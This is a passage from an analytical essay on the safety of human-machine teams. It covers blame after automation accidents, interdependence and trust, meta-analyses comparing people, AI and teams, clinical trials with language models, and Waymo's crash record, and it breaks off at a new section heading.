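After an accident like this, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Her main cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and Air France 447.

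The Patriot case fits her argument. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he accused the board of hindsight bias. In 2017, the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker, killing ten sailors. *Machine Failing* reports that the Navy initially blamed the crew here too, but that later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

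Blaming the operator can lead to more deaths if it leaves the machine unchanged. *Machine Failing* cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions come at the concept stage. By the time operators can point out a hazard, a redesign may be too expensive. The Army fielded an early Patriot interface even though, as Hawley recalled, it had proved so error-prone in his user tests that an insect landing on it could change the settings.

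The Uber crash supports Elish's argument less clearly. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore the legal blame for a system others had designed, yet she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. The official investigations also spread responsibility more widely than Elish's argument might suggest. The NTSB criticised Uber and Arizona's regulators as well as Vasquez, and the RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado.

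Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, makes a related argument about policies that require human oversight. In a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he reviewed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. When someone objects to the software, an agency can point to the person who checks it. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

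He wrote about government decisions rather than weapons or cars, but the US military's requirement for "positive human control" has much the same weakness. Hawley says that nobody has ever clearly defined it, and that in practice it may mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He thinks a system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

Green's argument is a reason to test whether human oversight works, but not to assume that it never does. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American nuclear missiles with the "highest" confidence. Horowitz and colleagues recount that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. If he had passed on the alert, the consequences could have been catastrophic.

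### Aviation's safety record

An obvious objection is that these accidents are a selected sample. Commercial aviation became far safer as airliners became more automated, when it should have become deadlier if automation generally made teams more dangerous.

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding in a 2024 paper:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
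|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39. Both 737 MAX crashes, which automation partly caused, happened in the last period and did not reverse the trend.

The worldwide trend doesn't show how much of this improvement came from automation, because other changes also made flying safer while cockpits were becoming more automated. Engines became more reliable, weather forecasting and air traffic control improved, and airlines trained crews to challenge one another's mistakes. Investigators also worked out the causes of crashes and pressed for repairs. The risk in 1978–1987 was already less than half that of the previous decade, even though airliners with computer displays and flight-management computers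 only entered service in the early 1980s and older aircraft flew alongside them for many years.

Comparing types of aircraft gives slightly better evidence of automation's effect. Airbus groups airliners into generations by cockpit technology and reports lower fatal accident rates for later generations. But newer aircraft differ from older ones in many ways besides automation, and Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison. Horowitz and colleagues also say that automation has made airliners safer, but they give no accident rates.

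The case for crediting ground-proximity warning systems is stronger than most, because they target one kind of crash, controlled flight into terrain, which became much rarer on airliners as the systems spread and improved. But these systems only warn the pilots, who keep flying the plane. The pilots don't lose practice or have to take over suddenly, so the systems' success is consistent with what Bainbridge wrote.

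Aviation is strong evidence that automation doesn't have to make a team more dangerous, but weaker evidence that other teams will be safe, because airlines pay for much of what Bainbridge recommended. They normally put two qualified pilots in the cockpit and retrain them regularly in simulators, and after Air France 447, regulators required more training in recovering from stalls. Uber, by contrast, had one operator, who was looking at a phone. The Army changed Patriot training after 2003, teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training was still too short and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

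## The case that interdependence and trust decide the outcome

On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system that worked as intended, instructing the cargo crew to descend and the passenger crew to climb. But an air traffic controller, who could not see those instructions, had just told the passenger crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Either the system's instructions or the controller's would probably have kept the aircraft apart on their own, but because the cargo crew followed the system and the passenger crew followed the controller, both aircraft descended.

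The controller had noticed the danger late, but German investigators also blamed the way aviation authorities had introduced the system, with incomplete and partly contradictory rules on how crews should use it.

Accidents like this support a third position: a team's safety depends on how the person and the machine depend on each other, and on whether people rely on the machine when they should. The quality of either one alone doesn't settle it. The same machine could then save lives or cause deaths, depending on the arrangement. This might explain why Auto GCAS, which needs nothing from the pilot, has done so much better than Uber's test car, which needed its operator to watch the road.

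### Required and opportunistic interdependence

Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), have developed the most practical version of this position. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), they and their colleagues wanted robots to work less like tools and more like teammates. *Coactive Design* (2014), also written with colleagues, turned the idea into a design method.

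The method starts from "capacity", meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a person or robot needs to do a job alone. A member that lacks some of these has to rely on others to make up for it, and this interdependence is called required, or "hard". For example, a robot that can lift up to 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier.

Interdependence can also be opportunistic, or "soft", when members could manage alone but would do better with help. Examples include warning a colleague to watch their step or mentioning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues observe that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle this optional help. Designers can easily leave out such help when they divide a job between the machine and the person. Uber's car could follow its route without showing the operator what it had detected, so sharing that information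 may have looked unnecessary until the car made a mistake.

To support either kind of interdependence, team members must meet three demands:

- **Observability:** others can see a member's status and what it knows about the task and surroundings, and can interpret what they see.
- **Predictability:** a member acts regularly enough for others to plan around it.
- **Directability:** members can influence one another, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

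The controller at Überlingen lacked observability, because his screen did not show what the collision-avoidance system had told the crews. But too much information can be as harmful as too little, so Johnson and colleagues aim for enough of each quality to support the relationships the team needs.

They illustrate this with a robot from a 2001 thesis by Terrence Fong. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not reliably tell whether it could drive over them. When it could not tell, it sent its operator a picture and a yes-or-no question. The picture made the obstacle observable, and the answer let the operator direct the robot. The operator also had to be able to predict that the robot would send the question before driving on.

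### A rescuer and a drone in a collapsed building

The method's main tool is the interdependence analysis table. Designers break a job into tasks and consider who could perform each one. They then rate how well that performer could manage alone and how much a teammate could help. The ratings are colours, which mean different things for the performer and the supporter:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
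|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task alone | Can make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must supply what is missing |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Suppose that a rescuer stands outside a collapsed building and watches images from a drone with a thermal camera. A small table for this invented team might look like this:

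| Task | Drone performs | Rescuer supports | Rescuer performs | Drone supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through a narrow gap | Yellow: may snag on cables | Yellow: warns of cables | Red: cannot fit | – |
| Find a trapped person | Yellow: may miss someone under dust | Yellow: checks unclear images | Orange: sees only the edge of the rubble | Orange: supplies images from inside |
| Judge whether a crew can enter | Red: cannot assess the structure | – | Yellow: may overlook hidden damage | Yellow: shows cracks inside |
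| Dig the person out | Red: cannot dig | – | Green: has a crew and tools | Green: shows the shortest route |

Designers can use the table to work out what the team needs. To help the drone find a trapped person, the rescuer must see the drone's images and know where it took them. The drone must stop whenever an image is unclear, and the rescuer must be able to send it back for a second look.

Each missing link could lead to a death. If the rescuer's screen shows rooms the drone never reached the same way as rooms it found empty, the crew may walk past a survivor, however good the drone's camera is.

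The ratings can also change during a search. If concrete blocks the radio signal, the rating for the rescuer's support changes from yellow to red, and the drone is left without help on tasks it can't do reliably. So designers have to decide in advance what the drone will do if this happens, such as fly back to where it last had a signal. The table shows where a fatal mistake could arise, but it contains no probabilities, so designers can't use it to estimate how many people would die.

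### A test with simulated robots

IHMC tried the method in 2013, in a virtual robotics contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each of 26 teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot in a disaster scenario. The robot had to walk over mud, hills and debris, connect a hose and turn on a valve, and drive a car. DARPA delayed the signals by at least half a second and limited how much data teams could send, to encourage them to make their robots more autonomous. IHMC instead sent more data so that its operator could stay involved, and accepted a penalty for doing so.

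For the hose task, the team first recorded a successful sequence of movements and had the robot replay it. This often failed, because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to. The team then let the operator preview each movement, and later also change, repeat or skip it. During the contest, the operator used 50 such sequences in the hose tasks. Half needed no intervention, and the operator recovered from all eight that failed.

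IHMC scored 52 out of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. This is encouraging, but the contest wasn't a controlled test of the method. The teams wrote different software, and IHMC had worked hard on its walking algorithm because the delay kept its operator from helping the robot balance. IHMC's robot also fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's. In a simulation the operator can get the robot up and try again, but a robot that falls on a trapped person could kill them.

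### Calibrated trust

Even if a machine's behaviour is easy to observe and direct, people still have to decide when to rely on it. Lee and See argue that trust guides this decision when people cannot fully understand a machine because it is too complex or the situation is unexpected. They say people can base this trust on how well the machine performs, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do.

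A driver who judges a self-steering car only by its performance may trust it after a hundred faultless trips in dry weather, but one who also knows that it steers by the lane markings can predict that it will struggle when snow covers them. Likewise, a rescuer who knows how a thermal camera works may trust it in a cold cellar but not beside a fire.

Trust also affects what people learn about a machine. People who rely on it see how it performs and can adjust their trust. If an early failure makes them stop using it, they may never find out that it has improved. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, for instance by showing the machine's past performance and by making its workings simple enough to understand.

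In a driving simulator study, *The More You Know*, Kraus et al. (2019) found that drivers' trust in an automated car rose as they used it, fell after a malfunction, and recovered when the car then worked properly. Drivers who had received clearer information about the system beforehand did not show the same fall. This fits Lee and See's view that people update their trust from experience and information. But steady trust isn't necessarily safer, because trust ought to fall if the malfunction is a sign of a lasting fault.

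Such results are hard to combine across studies. In a systematic review, Mehrotra et al. (2024) found no single definition of appropriate trust. One study may measure how much people say they trust a machine, while another records whether they follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Only the second directly measures behaviour that could save a life or lead to a death.

Even calibrated trust may not be enough. Suppose a rescuer correctly believes that a drone misses one trapped person in ten. That belief is accurate on average, but to decide which rooms to search again, the rescuer also needs signs that the drone is working poorly in a particular room, such as a blurred image or a low confidence score. Lee and See's account therefore depends partly on the observability that Johnson and colleagues ask for.

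### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies committee judged in 2022 that AI would not be good enough to work alone in many complex and novel situations for the foreseeable future, because it is brittle, has limited perception and hidden biases, and lacks a model of cause and effect. People would therefore have to manage it carefully. The committee thought an AI system for military command would have to be not only reliable but also a good teammate.

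AI has improved greatly since then, so the committee's judgement about what it can't do alone may be out of date. But the argument about teamwork doesn't depend on AI being weak, since people died at Überlingen even though the collision-avoidance system gave good instructions.

The committee also wrote that an effective human-AI team performs better than either member alone. This works better as a goal than as a prediction, because research cited in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two. Both statements can be true if many real teams are not effective, but then "effective" has to mean something other than "performs better".

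### Teammates or tools?

Researchers also disagree about whether to call machines teammates. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks the word encourages designers to imitate people when they should be building powerful tools that people control. He worries that people could lose control of machines as a result. The National Academies committee answers this kind of concern by saying that who directs whom depends on the task, not on the word "teammate".

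*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) raises the different objection that machines are not persons and have nothing to lose. If a drone's mistake sends a crew into an unstable room, the crew may die, but nothing comparable can happen to the drone. The paper warns that people lose sight of this difference when they replace "vulnerability" with "risk" or "uncertainty". It also warns that human-like features, such as a voice or eye contact, may lead people to expect abilities that a machine lacks. But it does not recommend banning words like "trust" and "team", since such bans rarely work.

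The same paper describes an experiment in which Walliser and colleagues had people treat a human or autonomous partner as either a teammate or a tool. People sent more messages about the task when they treated the partner as a teammate, and sent them equally often to humans and machines. But they acknowledged messages and discussed performance only with human partners. The word "teammate" may therefore change how people behave, but counting messages doesn't show whether the change makes anyone safer.

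Tsamados et al. (2024), writing mainly about defence and security, go further than the National Academies and argue that control of AI comes from people and machines acting together rather than from human supervision alone. This is a fair description of many systems, but it could make it harder to say who is responsible for a death.

A machine's design matters more for risk to life than whether people call it a teammate. A fire crew needs to see what a drone is doing, predict its next move and direct it, whatever they call it. Calling it a teammate could still do harm if it leads the crew to assume the drone will look out for them as a colleague would.

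### Lawless's entropy model

William Lawless, who argued that machines should intervene when people fail, has tried to turn interdependence into mathematics. His model uses entropy, which in physics is roughly a measure of disorder. He proposes a trade-off between two quantities:

*structural entropy production × maximum entropy production ≥ C*

Structural entropy production is roughly the energy a team wastes holding itself together. Lawless's examples are teammates who constantly fight and a couple who dislike each other but are still raising children. Maximum entropy production stands for the team's productivity when it can direct most of its energy to the job. C is a constant whose value he doesn't specify.

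Lawless concludes that teams which waste less on their structure can achieve more. But the formula alone does not imply this, because it sets a minimum for productive entropy and no maximum. If C were 12, a team with a structural entropy of 2 would need a productive entropy of at least 6. A wasteful team with a structural entropy of 6 would need at least 2, but it could have 10 and be more productive than the first team. To rule this out, Lawless must also assume that teams have a limited supply of energy, so that whatever they waste is unavailable for work. That assumption is plausible, but the conclusion depends heavily on it.

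His evidence comes from large organisations and countries. He compared the number of employees at the biggest oil producers and militaries, and found more redundancy in less free countries. He also used United Nations data on education, freedom and innovation in the Middle East and North Africa. These are indirect measures of how well institutions work. Nobody appears to have measured either kind of entropy in a working human-machine team, such as a pilot and an autopilot.

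Lawless applies a related idea to the Uber crash. He argues that a well-fitted team produces less entropy than its parts would separately, while a team whose members act independently produces at least as much. He thinks the car and its operator were acting independently. The car's display had not prompted the operator to do anything for almost 20 minutes before the crash, and the car did not detect that she had become complacent.

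He is right that the car and its operator were badly coordinated, but calling them "independent" is misleading. Uber had delayed the car's emergency response to avoid false alarms, which left the operator to handle sudden dangers while relying on the car to drive. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, their interdependence was required, but there was very little observability in either direction. Two independent safety systems might have prevented the death, since either could have stopped the car without waiting for the other.

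Redundancy is a further problem for the model. Lawless treats unnecessary team members as a source of waste, yet Uber had made its team leaner by cutting the operators in each car from two to one. He also repeats the official finding that Uber increased the risk by disabling the Volvo's own safety systems, described there as redundant. If he replied that a second operator or braking system isn't redundant when it prevents deaths, he would need a way to identify harmful redundancy before an accident.

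Even with good measurements, the model would predict productivity rather than deaths. A military unit could be well coordinated and very productive but still attack the wrong building. To predict deaths, Lawless, who calls his work "physics-in-progress", would still need to show how his quantities relate to the chance of a fatal error, and then test that relationship on teams he had not used to develop it.

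### Can "it depends" be wrong?

A claim that the outcome depends on interdependence can fit any result, because its supporters can judge how well a team worked together by whether it saved lives or killed someone. Lawless's account of the Uber crash has this weakness, since he diagnoses a lack of interdependence after the team has failed. Supporters can just as easily decide after an accident that someone's trust was badly calibrated.

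The claim is testable only if researchers name the conditions in advance. Before a drone enters service, they could fill in an analysis table and predict which missing links will cause it to miss survivors. They could then keep the same drone and rescuers but change what the rescuers can see or direct. If these changes made no difference, and the team found more people only when it had a better drone or more skilled rescuers, the third position would be wrong about that team.

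In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) call for similar precision about safety claims. They argue that a safety case is useful only in its intended context, so it should specify the environment and the faults it assumes. A drone, for example, may be safe only when it has a clear radio signal.

Auto GCAS shows that the third position is too strong as a general rule. When a pilot is unconscious, the outcome depends almost entirely on the machine. An analysis table would show this in advance, with the pilot marked red as both performer and supporter. Interdependence matters most when the person and the machine can each correct some of the other's mistakes.

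### How closer links can spread mistakes

Linking people and machines more closely can also make them fail together. Suppose a drone and a rescue crew each miss 10% of trapped people, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they search separately, both will miss only 1% of them. If the crew searches only where the drone has detected someone, the team misses 19%, which is the 10% the drone misses plus a tenth of the rest. But separate searches take longer, and some trapped people may die before they are reached.

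Topcu and colleagues warn that coordination between an autonomous system and its operator may also create new ways to fail, with consequences for safety. Johnson and colleagues similarly argue that solving one dependency can create another, which may need its own solution. For example, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate also needs a way to control where the dog goes.

The second Patriot shootdown followed this pattern. Putting the launchers on standby gave people a second look at each target, but it also made safety depend on everyone understanding what would happen when the launchers came off standby.

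Designers can reduce this danger by having teams share information but keep some checks separate. For example, a crew could use the drone's map to plan its search but still listen for voices in rooms the drone has marked empty.

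## Whether the team does better than the person or the machine alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, and the software alone was right 73% of the time. When people saw the software's answer before giving their own, they were right 69% of the time. Combining the two was therefore 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone but four points less accurate than the software alone, so whether it helped depends on which of them it is compared with.

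Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" to mean that a team does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" to mean that it does better than either the person or the machine alone. The hotel-review teams achieved augmentation but not synergy.

If the person has the final say, synergy depends on what happens when the two disagree:

*team's accuracy = chance that both are right + (chance that only one is right × chance that the person then picks the right answer)*

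These estimates assume that people keep an answer when the software agrees with it, that the team is wrong whenever both are wrong, and that people's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Under those assumptions, both were right on about 40% of the hotel reviews, and only one was right on about 48%. For the team to score 69% overall, people had to pick the right answer in about six out of ten of those disagreements. The software was right in about seven out of ten, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer.

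The same experimenters tested people on photographs of birds. People alone were right 81% of the time, the software 73%, and the two together 90%. By the same rough calculation, when the person and the software disagreed, the person picked the right answer nearly nine times out of ten. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

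Good judgement can't help when the person and the machine are both wrong, so correlated errors limit what any team can achieve. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives the conditions these correlations must meet for a team to beat both its members, and finds that they can be surprisingly strict. Current AI models did not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting tests, and prompting the models to make different mistakes from people had little effect.

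### The 2024 meta-analysis

To find out which of these results was more typical, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 results.

The experiments used different scoring systems, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

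*g ≈ (team's average score − comparator's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores*

A positive g means that the team did better. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the better of the two, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
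| Team against the better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Team against person alone, where the AI was stronger | +0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

Where the AI outperformed the person, teams did much better than the person alone but much worse than the AI alone, so supporters and critics of human-machine teams can both find their best evidence in the same experiments.

Teams did worse than their better member alone when choosing among fixed options (−0.27), but possibly better when creating something such as a text or an image (+0.19, which could be due to chance). Many decisions that put lives at risk, such as whether to brake a car or operate on a patient, are choices among fixed options.

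These averages give only limited support for removing people. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are weak evidence about machines that step in by themselves, as Auto GCAS does. Results also varied widely between experiments. Researchers can identify the better of the two, person or machine, after an experiment, but a hospital has to know beforehand whether its software is better than its doctors at the cases it will see. Where law or ethics rules out full automation, it is more useful to compare the team with the person alone.

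### Newer models

Most of the AI in the 2024 review classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results, from 54 experiments, allowed a comparison with AI alone. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall against the better of the two to 0.20.

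Better AI has therefore not solved the problem, at least in these experiments. It could even make synergy harder, because a more accurate machine leaves fewer mistakes for a person to correct, and a wrong correction can do more damage on average.

AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for this review. A second AI system, from a different family of models, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but describe this as a sanity check. They accepted only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, the sample probably includes few of the newest models.

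Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the work did better than other teams. This result was exploratory, and other features of those experiments might explain it. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that fixed the division of labour in advance, too few to show a clear effect.

### Doctors with language models

Trials with doctors are a more relevant test, because the participants are experts and the task resembles their work. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but doctors who had access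 to it gained almost none of that advantage.

One suggested explanation was that doctors didn't know how to prompt the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore customised GPT-4 to work with them. It analysed each case, compared its answers with the doctor's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. Seventy doctors used it on the same cases and with the same marking scheme as in the earlier trial:

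| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor answers first, then sees the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctor sees the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently because it uses the median. Either way, the AI had the highest score, but the trial was too small to show whether it was better than the teams. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the trial's preprint, reports that the AI's score came from only 30 responses. The trial therefore shows that a better-designed team can close most of the gap with the machine, but it doesn't show that the doctors improved on the AI's performance.

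Average scores may also hide the changes that matter most for safety. The AI reduced the number of very low scores, which could save more lives than slightly improving good answers. But when doctors saw the AI's answer after giving their own, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases, though they rose in 36%.

The doctor's answer also influenced the AI's second opinion, even though the researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering that answer. In a sample of cases where the AI could see the doctor's answer, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it could not. A doctor might take this agreement as confirmation when the AI had partly copied the doctor's answer.

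Studies with other models also found large gains for doctors. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones, although some of the gain may have come from seeing each case twice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 doctors rose from 71% to 83%. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor took the model's advice only 64% of the time.

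Reviews agree that doctors usually do better with AI than without it, but not that the team usually does better than AI alone. In the 52 clinical studies covered by an analysis in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, teams rarely got the full benefit of combining human and AI strengths, and junior doctors gained more than senior ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that doctors with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. Their evidence was thin, as only two studies contributed to the estimate for diagnostic accuracy, and its confidence interval ran from a 92% fall to a 33-fold rise.

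Asking one doctor to accept or reject one machine's advice may also be a poor way to combine them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI models gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people and models made systematically different mistakes. This is more encouraging than the forecasting results, and it suggests hospitals could gain by pooling separate opinions. But pooling would take longer than asking one doctor, and the study used written cases rather than patients.

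*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients.

### The case for removing the person

If a machine makes fewer fatal errors than a person, adding a human supervisor saves lives only if the supervisor corrects more fatal errors than he or she introduces. Suppose a machine makes ten fatal errors in 100,000 decisions. A supervisor corrects five of them but also overrides 40 good decisions, and ten of those overrides kill someone. The team makes 15 fatal errors, five more than the machine would have made alone. On this view, the supervisor adds risk, and people accept it because they find a human presence reassuring.

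Cars provide some of the best evidence because public roads have both partly automated cars, which a driver must supervise, and driverless taxis.

Partial automation has a poor record of keeping drivers attentive. Gupta (2026), in the opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found acceptable safeguards in only one of 14 systems. The institute rated features such as attention monitoring, not crash rates. In 2024, it and its sister organisation also found little evidence in crash and insurance data for some Nissan and BMW models that partial automation prevented crashes. Tesla publishes more favourable figures for its own system, but drivers use such systems heavily on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway.

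Automatic emergency braking has a better record than partial automation. It roughly halves crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, according to Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. The person drives and the machine intervenes only in an emergency, much as Auto GCAS does. So the evidence against partial automation is a reason to avoid making people supervise a machine, but not a reason to avoid every human-machine team.

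Waymo's own figures are far better than those for either kind of assistance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison that the company lists, and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports its main results. Waymo has since published figures to June 2026 using the same general method:

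| Reduction compared with human drivers | Peer-reviewed study, 56.7 million miles | Waymo's website, 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes causing serious injury or death | 85% | 95% |
| Crashes injuring pedestrians | 92% | 93% |
| Crashes injuring cyclists | 82% | 86% |
| Crashes injuring motorcyclists | 82% | 82% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault and injuries to people outside the car.

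### How far to trust the driverless record

A fair comparison between Waymo's taxis and human drivers has to cover similar driving conditions. Waymo's researchers used police records from the counties where its taxis operate, and gave more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. They excluded motorways from both the taxi and human data, so the results apply only to surface streets. They couldn't adjust for the time of day because the traffic data were annual, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The cities in the comparison get little snow. Analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

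The figures compare the taxis with average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, often in older cars, so they don't show that the taxis are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this: over 25 million miles, the taxis had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people. Those drivers still included drunk and distracted ones, and Waymo described the study as under peer review.

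Waymo's role in the research is a reason for caution, because the company collects the data, chooses the methods and benefits from good results. But it must report its crashes to the US federal safety regulator, and other researchers can download the data and check the calculations. Many human drivers also never call the police after a crash, which would tend to make them look safer in the comparison. Bias alone seems unlikely to explain a difference of 95%.

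Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet with the average death rate would be expected to have about three in 271 million miles. It would still have about a 4% chance of recording none and a 16% chance of recording no more than one. The national average includes motorways and is only a rough guide, but the calculation shows that such small numbers of deaths are limited evidence of how safe a fleet is.

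Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Their software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are a useful substitute for real-world data, but they can't include fatal crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

More driving could offset a lower crash rate. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by over 80% for its service to increase the number of crashes, but its own figures imply a much larger margin. If its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose. There is no such margin when passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, because those trips replace no human driving.

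The serious-injury figures are good evidence that Waymo's taxis are safer than the average driver on the streets where they operate, but weaker evidence that removing the human supervisor made them safer. Waymo's cars also differ from partially automated cars in their sensors, software, maps and where they drive. To isolate the supervisor's effect, researchers would have to compare the same car on the same roads with and without a supervisor.

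Waymo's system still includes people, so it isn't a machine working entirely alone. When a car doesn't understand what it sees in an unusual situation, it can ask a remote worker for information. But Waymo has removed the person who would have to take the wheel within a second.

### The case for keeping the person

The best reason to keep people involved is that a machine with an excellent average record may fail badly in a situation its designers did not foresee, as Waymo's remote workers illustrate. Vaccaro and colleagues make a related point about fields such as radiology, where a few errors do far more harm than the rest. Suppose that a machine makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases and ten of them are fatal, while a doctor and the machine together make 150 mistakes but only five fatal ones. An experiment that scored every mistake equally would wrongly rank the machine above the team, even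 though the team makes half as many fatal mistakes.

The most famous example is from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rejected a satellite warning that the United States had launched five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rockets. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved many more missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He could judge whether such an attack made sense, which the warning system could not do because it only classified the signals it received. His knowledge of strategy was useful because it did not depend on the satellites, so it was unlikely to fail for the same reason they did.

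Engineers could in principle program a warning system to make the same check, by treating a five-missile attack as suspicious and waiting for radar to confirm it. But they would have to think of that case first, and the argument for keeping a person is that nobody can list every strange situation in advance. This argument is good wherever mistakes are catastrophic and there is time to think. It is much weaker on the road, where an unusual situation may leave a driver less than a second to react.

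Petrov's decision shows that a person can correct a machine in such a situation, but not how often people would. If we treat it as one success in one attempt, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even this interval is too optimistic, since we know about Petrov only because he was right. If an officer had passed on a false alarm and started a nuclear war, few people might have survived to record it. Petrov was also unsure, so another officer with the same information might have reported an attack.

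As with accident reports, calculating a rate would require data on the cases that never became famous. It would also require counting how often officers dismiss a real attack, because an officer who dismisses every alarm would have been right in 1983 but would also make that mistake. Nuclear attacks are too rare for anyone to measure that error in practice. Exercises could help, but officers who suspect a test may behave differently.

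People can also add their own mistakes. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) contrasts Petrov with a US intelligence analyst whose AI-assisted report wrongly said that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported in September 2026 that military planes were already in the air when the error was discovered. It's not clear how the analyst used the AI or how the error was found, so the incident doesn't show how often people catch such mistakes either.

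## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

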